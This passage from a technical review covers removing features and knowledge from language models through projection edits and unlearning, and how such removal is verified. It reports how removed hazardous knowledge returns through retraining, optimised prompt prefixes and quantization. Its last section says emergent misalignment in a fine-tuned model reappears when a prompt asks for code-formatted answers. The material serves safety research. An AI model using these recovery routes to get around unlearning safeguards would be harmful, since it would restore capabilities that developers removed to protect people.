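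The two accounts are closer than they sound. The backups in GPT-2 were already partly active before the edit, contributing 0.57 logits, and Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit responded linearly. The difference still matters for choosing an edit, because a Jacobian from the unedited model includes linear compensation but misses a backup that switches on only after a large change.

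Both kinds of repair may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the opposing contributions of other heads fell almost to zero.

Normalisation seems to explain only a small part of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues, who trace this explanation to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the scale factors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

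Layers also oppose each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that in five of the seven model families tested, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The correction grew with the size of the previous output. Deleting something that the next layer would mostly have cancelled may therefore change the final output very little.

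Henry found that, in every model tested, removing a concept's direction at the best single site only partly suppressed the concept. When the direction is removed at several sites, an early edit can make the directions measured at later sites out of date. Concept scrubbing was designed to avoid this problem.

### Zero may not be neutral

Setting a component to zero can also add a misleading signal. Suppose an activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so the neutral value is 4. False statements are normally 1 below neutral, but zero is 4 below, so a later module that reads this activation would receive a "false" signal four times as strong as normal, whether the statement is true or false. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zeroing changes the activation by a different amount for each pair of statements, and that the data determines this amount.

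LEACE avoids most of this problem because it subtracts only the part of the activation that differs from the mean. Static projection also removes the average component, but an editor could add it back through a bias. The bias is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the feature.

### The toy model with compensation

In the toy model, module A writes the unwanted feature a along the first axis and module B writes a second copy along the third. The score is 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, and the wanted signal is b. Suppose B writes 2a − h₁ instead of a. In the unedited model h₁ = a, so B still writes a. But for every unit an edit removes from h₁, B writes one more unit.

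With a = 2 and b = 5, the correct score after removal is 5.

| Edit | Score if B ignores A | Score if B compensates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 11 |
| Project (1, 0, 0) out of both modules | 7 | 9 |
| Project (1, 0, 1)/√2 out of both modules | 5 | 4.5 |
| Jacobian-based edit of both columns that carry a | 5 | 6.33 |
| Project out the plane containing both directions | 5 | 5 |

The edit along (1, 0, 1)/√2 leaves the final stream at (−0.5, 5, 0.5). This has no component along the removed direction, as the proof for static projection guarantees, but the score still depends on a.

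The Jacobian-based edit fails because editing B changes how A affects the score. In the unedited model, each unit that A writes along the first axis adds 2 to the score directly and subtracts 1 through B, so A's pulled-back direction is (1, 1, 1). Once B is edited, its output no longer affects the score, so A's direction is out of date. If the editor changes B first and then recomputes A's direction, that direction becomes (2, 1, 1) and the final score is 5. Working backwards from the last layer might help in a real model too, but it requires recomputing the Jacobian after each edit.

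### Removing a concept from a looped transformer

Compensation is especially visible in a looped transformer, which passes the stream through the same layers several times. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. They projected out Jacobian-lens directions while the model ran and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

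Removing one concept's direction in the second loop changed none of 42 answers. Removing it in the second, third and fourth loops left 71% of answers correct. The later loops seem to recompute the missing concept from the context. Wang and Reid saw this happen when they swapped one concept for another in the second loop only. In the trials where the swap failed, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of the second loop to 44 by the end of the fourth, when the original answer was back in first place.

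Removing ten directions in the second loop left 6 of the 42 answers correct. A control that removed ten directions for random words left 87–97% of answers correct across the three models tested.

However, Wang and Reid chose the ten lens directions that best reconstructed the current activation at each layer and position. These directions don't all belong to one concept, and zeroing them removed much of what the model was representing there. Zeroing the same number of random directions probably removed far less. The result shows that later loops can't recover from a broad loss, but it doesn't show that a concept occupies ten directions.

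The contrast was also much smaller in Qwen3.6-27B, which has no loops. There, 72% of answers survived the removal of one direction and 64% survived the removal of ten.

In Huginn-0125, which repeats a four-layer core 16 times, the timing of the removal mattered more. Removing ten directions near the end left none of 28 answers correct, but removing them slightly earlier left 27 correct.

All of these were run-time edits. Ouro's four loops share their weights, so a static projection would act in every loop. Later loops couldn't write the concept back along the same direction, though they might write it along another.

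### Which kind of edit the evidence favours

The main advantage of a complete static projection is that the editor doesn't have to predict which components will compensate. Even a dormant backup component can't write along a direction that has been removed from its writer matrix. The projection fails if the backup uses a different direction. Removing a larger subspace makes this failure less likely but puts more unrelated features at risk.

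The evidence on interactions and on straight-line compensation favours Jacobian-based edits, because the Jacobian accounts for both to first order. Dormant backups count against these edits, particularly when the editor changes only the columns that matter most in the unedited model. Repeating the search after each edit, as Gong and colleagues do for heads, could find backups that the first search missed.

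None of these experiments compares the two kinds of edit directly. Nadaf's projection covered six of 96 writer matrices, DV-Lens changed at most 5% of columns and often pushed far past zero, and Wang and Reid did not edit weights. A fair comparison would remove the same feature from the same model with a complete static projection and with a Jacobian-based weight edit, using the same number of directions and stopping at the neutral value in both cases. It would also need random edits that change the activations by the same amount as a control, since random edits matched only on the number of directions can be too mild.

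## Which tests show that a feature has stopped acting

An edit can make one probe fail, or stop one kind of answer, while the feature still acts elsewhere, so verification requires several tests. The first should check that the edit was made correctly, because a mistake there would make the later results meaningless.

### Checking the arithmetic

The editor runs varied texts through the edited model and compares its activations with the values the edit should produce. After a static projection, h·r should be zero up to rounding after every module. After LEACE, the feature should have almost no covariance with any entry of the activation, on both new texts and those used to fit the map. After a weak Jacobian-based edit, the score should change by about the predicted amount. These checks should use the saved weights in their final number format, because rounding weights to fewer bits can bring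 back a small component along r.

A test can show that the editor removed the chosen direction without showing that the direction carried the feature. Henry reports a case where the direction mostly didn't carry it. Projecting a concept's measured direction out of Gemma-2-2B did not lower a probe's score for detecting the concept (0.948 before, 0.95 after). The same edit to GPT-2 lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. According to Henry, Gemma-2 spreads each concept over many more directions, so 250 pairs of texts are too few to estimate one direction reliably.

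### Training new probes

The next test is whether newly trained probes can find the feature in the edited model. The old probe can fail even when the feature is still present. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 and appears in both entries of a two-entry activation, but the old probe uses only the first. Zeroing the first entry reduces the old probe to chance accuracy, while a new probe can read the feature perfectly from the second. Similarly, if an edit overshoots and reverses the feature's sign, the old probe is wrong every time, but a new probe learns the reversed sign and is right every time.

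In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) uses an existing probe to set the strength of an edit to an image generator. Baker searches for the weakest edit after which the probe detects the concept in at most 5% of the image patches where it detected it before, and allows strengths far past zero. Baker warns that later parts of the network can restore the concept, and therefore also tests the finished images.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* tests erasure by training new linear probes afterward. In two cases, the probes' balanced accuracy (50% is chance) was 66.3% and 73.0% after LEACE removed one direction, compared with 89.3% and 92.7% after a random direction was removed. INLP with 20 directions gave about the same result as LEACE. Neither method reduced the probes to chance on held-out data. The LEACE result is compatible with the LEACE theorem, given the limits of the theorem's guarantee.

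The editor should also train MLP probes, test several layers after the edit, and repeat the tests within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* found that an attribute erased with LEACE was still predictable within groups of the task, with an AUC of 0.860 to 0.900.

However, a probe can stay above chance even if the edited model no longer uses the feature, so chance is not always the right target. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations just before it responded. The probe predicted with 86.6% balanced accuracy whether the model would ask a clarifying question or answer directly. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had written none of the responses, still reached 72%, because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and both models represent that. An edited model reads the same prompts as the original, so a probe can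 still use such differences between them.

### Measuring behaviour on new prompts

The behavioural test needs prompts that were not used to find the direction or choose the edit's strength. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* uses 100 questions written for each topic, half to choose settings and half for the final test.

A single wrong answer can show that the feature still acts, but good results show only that it rarely acts on prompts like those in the test. The prompts should therefore vary in wording, language and format. The PISCES edits, for example, worked much better on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

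The editor can measure behaviour by having a judge read the model's answers or by comparing log-probabilities. Nadaf used log-probability margins for the persona edits.

**Judged answers** are closer to what users see, but judges make mistakes. Jalal-Kamali had six language models label each answer and used the most common label from the five that had not written the answer. When the judges labeled the same answers again with the same instructions, 96.3% of their labels stayed the same. At that rate, about two labels might change by chance in a test of 50 prompts.

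**Log-probability margins** can be measured without a judge and can detect changes too small to alter the answers. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because a margin can shrink a lot without changing the answer. If the margin in favour of a bad answer falls from 6 nats to 2, the odds fall from about 400 to 1 to about 7 to 1, but the bad answer is still more likely.

A margin also covers only the wordings the researcher supplied. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to forget which language an author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's reply still contained the word "English".

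In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such measures on models whose knowledge was known. They trained 30 models on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar data without those facts, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. The AUC was 0.82 for the plain probability of the answer, 0.79 for word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE), and 0.95 for the Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of false and true answers. The Truth Ratio's result is mildly encouraging for margins, which are also relative measures. None of the 12 measures used a judge.

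The ranking of measures may not hold for other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on a model that takes both images and text. When it combined this kind of accuracy with robustness to later changes in the model, two word-overlap measures ranked first and second.

It seems sensible to use margins when searching for an edit and judged answers when deciding whether it worked.

### Measuring what else changed

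The editor has to check the results for the target together with those for everything that should stay. An edit that does nothing has perfect specificity, and *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) notes that methods which fail to remove knowledge naturally keep their specificity close to the original model's. A ruined model can't answer questions about the target, but it can't answer other questions either.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on three kinds of content: the target content (hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP), neighbouring content (ordinary virology, college biology and computer security), and other content (general knowledge and Wikipedia text). The table gives the results for six methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy columns show the percentage of the original accuracy lost, and the perplexity columns show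 how many times larger perplexity became.

| Method | Accuracy lost, target | Accuracy lost, neighbours | Perplexity, neighbours | Perplexity, general text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 10² | 1.0 |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | 10³⁰ | 1.1 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 10⁵ | 1.0 |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% | 10²⁸ | 1.0 |
| ATU | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ |

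RMU had the largest gap between the first two columns, at 20.5 points, followed by NPO (13.0), SimNPO (9.1), Adaptive-RMU (4.7) and DPO (2.7). The other seven methods had almost no gap or a negative one, because they either barely changed the model or severely damaged it.

In the DPO row, the model lost little accuracy on neighbouring multiple-choice questions, and its perplexity on general text did not change. But its perplexity on neighbouring texts rose by a factor of about 10²⁸, so it could no longer predict them usefully. An editor who tested only with multiple-choice questions and general text would have missed this damage.

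Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each edit changed the model's sensitivity to its weights, using squared gradients of the loss. DPO changed sensitivity more on the neighbouring content (17.8%) than on the target (7.6%). Across the 12 methods, the gap in sensitivity had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). They treat a large internal change as a reason to test further rather than as proof of damage.

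A more direct measure of side effects is the change in output probabilities on texts unrelated to the target. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities pᵢ and the edited model gives them qᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities to the edited model's is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely token is the same, so accuracy does not change, but the divergence is 0.23 nats. The average divergence can be low even when a few prompts are badly damaged, so the editor should also look at the largest values. The divergence also can't show whether a change is harmful.

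The choice of neighbours matters too. For each facial attribute they erased, Avitan and colleagues tested the five most correlated attributes and the five least correlated. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks choose neighbours by topic or by the people and things involved, and instead tests the same concept under different intentions. This is closer to what a developer needs if a model should discuss a pathogen with a student but not help someone spread it.

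### Controls with random directions

If removing a feature's direction changes the model's behavior, the editor still has to show that removing another direction would not have the same effect. The usual control is to remove a random direction, or a random subspace of the same rank.

Henry ran this control on the same 17 concepts and 29 models as before, which give 493 pairs of concept and model. Henry measured separation, the distance between the average activations with and without the concept, relative to their spread. Projecting out the concept's direction lowered the separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, while projecting out a random direction lowered it by 0.07%. The concept's direction had a larger effect than any of the ten random directions in all 472 pairs compared.

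The other 21 pairs were left out because removing the concept's direction had not reduced separation. Most came from GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, where the removal often increased separation. Counting all 21 as failures would lower the success rate from 100% to about 96%, so the main conclusion holds. But the 66.3% average covers only pairs in which the edit reduced separation.

Beating a random direction is also easy in a wide model. In a stream of width d, a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, so editing along it has little effect. Henry found a median ratio of about 2,550 between the effect of the feature edit and that of the random one, but the ratio roughly doubled whenever the width doubled, so Henry doesn't treat it as a measure of how specific the edit is.

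A harder control uses a random direction that carries as much activation variance as the feature's direction. Suppose the feature's direction has a variance of 40 and an ordinary random direction has a variance of 1. Removing the feature then takes away far more of the activation, whatever it represents. The editor can build a fairer control by mixing the random direction g with a high-variance principal component p at right angles to it:

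v = √(1 − m)·g + √m·p.

If the variance along p is 200, the variance along v is (1 − m) + 200m, which equals 40 when m is about 0.196. Using a different mixture of several leading components for each control prevents the controls from all sharing the same p. Static projection also removes the average component, so an editor using it should match the mean of (h·v)² instead of the variance.

If removing the feature's direction damages the target behaviour much more than these controls do, the size of the edit can't fully explain the damage. This doesn't rule out that the direction also encodes a correlated feature.

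The control also has to match the number and depth of the edited layers. Henry claimed that certain layers were especially good places to remove a concept. In the original comparison, editing those layers did better than the control in 94.5% of 382 pairs, but the edit covered 2.57 layers on average and the control covered only one, usually at a shallower depth. When both covered the same number of layers at similar depths, the chosen layers did better in only 53.3% of all 493 pairs, and Henry withdrew the claim.

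### Refitting the direction on separate halves

A direction may work only because it fits incidental patterns in the examples used to find it. To test this, the editor splits the examples in half, finds a direction on each half and tests it on the other half.

Jalal-Kamali used 100 mildly awkward requests, such as one to draft a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B had responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction as the difference in average activation at layer 40 between those 42 prompts and the other 58, then projected it out at all 80 layers while the model ran.

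| Clarifying questions out of 50 | No edit | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted on the first half, tested on the second | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Fitted on the second half, tested on the first | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random edits changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, but hardly changed how often the model asked for clarification. The control matched the fitted direction's length, which doesn't affect a projection, but not its variance.

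The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they were much the same. Ridge regression separated the test prompts about as well, but its directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29. Good predictions on new prompts therefore don't guarantee a stable direction.

The edited model still asked 14 clarifying questions, nine in the first half and five in the second. Two of the nine were responses to prompts that the unedited model had answered directly, so 12 of the original cases remained.

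Errors in the estimated direction could explain some of the clarification requests that remain after removal. If the two estimates have independent errors of equal size, a cosine of 0.82 between them implies a cosine of √0.82, or about 0.91, between each estimate and the true direction. Removing the estimate would then leave 1 − 0.82, or about 18%, of the feature's reading along the true direction. The model may also have other ways of deciding to ask for clarification. Estimating the direction from more prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because it should reduce the error in the direction.

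### How much zero failures can show

Suppose an edited model gives 2,100 answers and none shows the feature. If the true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²¹⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2100) ≈ 0.14%.

But suppose the answers come from 83 prompts, with about 25 answers to each. If some prompts reliably bring out the feature and others never do, 25 answers to one prompt are hardly more informative than one. Counting only the prompts as independent gives

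p = 1 − 0.05^(1/83) ≈ 3.5%.

The same clean result is therefore compatible with a failure rate 25 times higher. The appropriate bound depends on the correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt. A common approximation for the effective number of answers is 2,100/(1 + 24.3ρ). With ρ = 0.1, this gives about 610 effective answers and a bound of about 0.5%.

When there are no failures, the editor cannot estimate ρ from the results. The editor could estimate ρ from the unedited model, although the edit may have changed it, or could report the cautious figure of 3.5%. Testing more prompts would lower that figure, but collecting more answers to the same prompts would not.

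These bounds hold only if the test prompts resemble the ones users will write and the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the bounds rise to about 0.18% and 4.4%.

Jalal-Kamali reports an upper limit of 4% for behaviours that never appeared in 100 prompts. This limit is slightly higher than the one calculated above because it comes from a two-sided Wilson interval. Results from experiments on many models may similarly not be independent. Henry's 17 concepts tend to succeed or fail together within a model, so Henry tested whether success rates were consistent across the 29 models instead of treating the 493 concept-model pairs as independent.

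### Ranking the methods

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and tried 27 settings for each. They combined ten measures into scores for forgetting, privacy (how hard it is to tell that the model was trained on the data) and usefulness. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The last column below adds their ordinary average for comparison.

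| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without the target data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

SimNPO ranked first, RMU a close second, and GradDiff last. With an ordinary average, GradDiff would have ranked second. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that combining the scores differently can produce very different rankings.

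The first row shows that a higher forgetting score is not always better. A model that never saw the target data scored only 0.31, presumably because it could still guess parts of the answers. GradDiff's 0.97 therefore means that its model avoids the correct answers more than one that never saw the data.

Neither this benchmark nor TRIAGE includes a projection edit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* does compare one with RMU and CRISP. Adding open questions and general knowledge to the multiple-choice results gives a fuller picture for Llama-3.1-8B:

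| Edit | Target, multiple choice | Target, open questions | Similar topics, multiple choice | Similar topics, open questions | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 67.1% | 92.4% | 79.3% | 65.0% |
| MLP projection | 43.8% | 10.7% | 75.1% | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 43.4% | 59.3% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 44.9% | 62.2% |

Of the methods compared, the projection removed the least knowledge of the target on both multiple-choice and open questions. It did the most damage to knowledge of similar topics on the multiple-choice questions but preserved it best on the open ones. The projection covered only the MLPs, so a complete static projection might rank differently.

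### Whether current tests are conclusive

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is. One objection is that the result depends on the form of the answer. The paper studies an attack that puts an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Under this attack, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on hazardous biology questions when the researchers took the most probable answer letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

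The format also affected comparisons between methods. RMU and NPO both made a related attack slightly less successful when models only had to choose a letter. When models had to write the answer, RMU still reduced the attack's success, but NPO raised it above its level on the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format, because a model that can still produce the information in any one of them has not forgotten it.

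They also object that a test can supply the information it is supposed to detect. An attack string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and specifying the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits. A successful attack might therefore supply the answers instead of recovering them from the model. Retraining tests can have the same problem.

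To support this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it memorised them, then used that model to optimise a string. Putting the string in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This result shows that a high score after an attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed. It is weaker evidence that the string contained the answers, because the original model had never gone through unlearning and the string may have helped it use knowledge it already had. Repeating the experiment with invented facts that the original model could not know would distinguish between the two explanations.

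## Can the removed feature be brought back?

An edited model can still have knowledge in its weights even if it answers every question as though it had never learned it. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts, each in its own weight wᵢ, and multiplies each by a shared weight g, so that its answer about fact i is g·wᵢ. Setting g to 0 makes the model fail on every fact. Setting every wᵢ to 0 does the same, so no test of the answers can distinguish the two edits.

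A little retraining can bring back the whole feature if the editor removed it by setting g to 0. Training on a handful of facts raises g again, and all 1,000 answers return. If the editor instead set the wᵢ to 0, the same training restores only the facts it covers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found this gap between behaviour and weights in real networks. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's token probabilities, on texts in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a third network from random weights to copy the same probabilities. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They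 found the same pattern when they used multiplication and division in place of Korean.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Relearning speed is hard to interpret by itself, because retraining on the removed facts also teaches them. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events.
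2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

If retraining a model on the dates of other events brings back the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, that year must still have been in the weights, because the other dates, such as the release of *Pac-Man* in 1980, don't reveal it.

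The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that year. Unlearning has removed the year if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information.

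In 2024, Deeb and Roger ran this test on Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the target facts while lowering it on other text. These experiments produced the recovery rates above 88% for knowledge from pretraining. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining.

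They also checked that the test works when the model certainly still has the knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by updating only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If every fact in the earlier example had its own gate gᵢ, retraining on some facts would not open the gates of the others, so the recovery rate would be low even though the knowledge was still present.

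### The baseline: a model that never learned it

The test also needs a control to measure how much a model with nothing to recover learns from retraining. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, where chance is 25%.

This control changes how the recovery rate should be read. Because the rate is relative to the original model's accuracy, it doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone. If the original scores close to 100%, a model that knows nothing still gets a rate of about 31%. A rate that subtracts the baseline would be clearer:

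(edited − never trained) / (original − never trained).

When the edited model scores 70%, the never-trained model 30% and the original model 80%, the ordinary recovery rate is 87.5% and the corrected rate is 80%.

On the birthdays, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, close to what complete removal would give, but RMU's rate was still high. The model had learned these birthdays in a short fine-tune, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which are built on invented facts, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

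### Which edits resist retraining

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether unlearning becomes permanent when it is strong enough. They applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, an open language model, to make it forget scientific abstracts and code. They used gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the target texts, and then briefly retrained the model on all the forgotten texts. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on those texts and 65.5% on the texts to be kept.

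| Learning rate | Forgotten texts, after unlearning | Forgotten texts, after retraining | Kept texts, after unlearning | Kept texts, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The results on the forgotten texts don't distinguish recovery from new learning, because the model was retrained on the same texts used to test it. The kept texts are better evidence of recovery, since accuracy on them rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though retraining didn't include them. A brief fine-tune is very unlikely to have taught a ruined model that much from scratch. At the highest learning rate, the damage was permanent, but the whole model had been destroyed.

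Xu and colleagues found one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without general collapse. The method changed only the weights with the most influence on the target. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining. However, the retraining used kept texts and none of the forgotten ones. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance.

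Two papers examine what makes an edit last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's activations, and that retraining easily reverses these changes but is much less effective at reversing changes to minor components. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) predicts an edit's resistance to retraining from whether the change is concentrated in weights that matter for the target and spares those that matter for everything else. It argues against judging an edit by how far it moves the weights, because random damage also moves them a long way.

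The gains in resistance to retraining can be large on the tests used. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) starts from NPO, a method that treats the target texts as rejected answers, and adds a procedure called BECON. On biosecurity questions, three epochs of retraining lowered NPO's unlearning score from 0.74 to 0.49, while the combined method stayed at 0.74. With 60 retraining examples, NPO scored 0.37 and the combined method scored 0.64, so the added resistance has limits.

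Among the edits that target particular features, PISCES and EMBER both improved resistance to retraining. None of these experiments tested retraining after a complete static projection. Such a projection leaves the modules that read the direction intact, so retraining only has to change some writer matrix so that it writes to the direction again.

### Never learning it, or learning it where it can be deleted

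Models that never learned the target are the most resistant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out texts related to biological threats. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining data. Another sent some of those documents to a small classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training and did not measurably reduce general abilities.

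The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But filtering only helps developers training a model from scratch, and it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

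In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model learn the target in weights chosen in advance, much as Fraser and Wielopolski did with the colour red. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Texts labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. On some of the other texts, the model ran with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training the model on Wikipedia, the researchers deleted the reserved weights.

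Each model was then retrained on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which nothing had been removed.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
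| Biology learned in reserved weights, then deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The reserved weights gave seven times the resistance of RMU and matched strict filtering. Reaching the same general ability took about 5–6% more computation. Shilov and colleagues used small models and measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer dangerous questions.

### Distilling an edited model into a fresh one

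A developer can edit a trained model and then distil it, which means training a new network to copy its outputs. The new network learns the edited model's behaviour but doesn't inherit anything left in the old weights that no longer affects that behaviour. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialised one made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

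Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the edited network and repairing it by distillation. The method, UNDO, replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218. Larger values of α gave more resistance but needed longer repairs. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the data needed labels.

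The results on a realistic target were less clear. On Gemma-2-2B and the hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP, UNDO improved resistance but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute UNDO's result to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining used. The distilled copy also reproduces the faults of the model it imitates, so distillation can't make up for an edit that leaves the feature visible in the outputs.

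### Lower numerical precision

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. A simple form is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, four bits give steps of 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With eight bits the steps are 0.00625, and the two values stay distinct.

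In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge after unlearning with methods that also protect general ability, but 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. These methods use small learning rates to avoid side effects, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this keeps the edited weights so close to the originals that many round to the same values. Larger weight changes survived rounding better but risked more damage to the model's other abilities.

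*KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method that avoids this failure. Its effect held at both eight-bit and four-bit precision, though the model lost some general ability at four bits.

Rounding the weights should be less likely to restore a feature removed by projection than one removed by fine-tuning, although the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues covered only fine-tuning methods. Projecting r = (0.6, 0.8) out of the column (1, 3) gives (−0.8, 0.6). Rounding that to steps of 0.25 gives (−0.75, 0.5), whose component along r is −0.05, compared with 3 before the edit. In a wide matrix, the projection changes each weight much less, but the rounding errors also tend to cancel when summed along r.

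### Return under a trigger

A feature that does not show up in ordinary tests can still reappear when the prompt resembles the texts the model learned it from. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. They tested changes to training rather than edits to weights.

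Mixing the bad examples with harmless ones did not reliably prevent misaligned answers. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked it to format its answers like code. Another experiment had better results by training the model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The rate was then near zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the code format, compared with 0% for a model not trained on insecure code.

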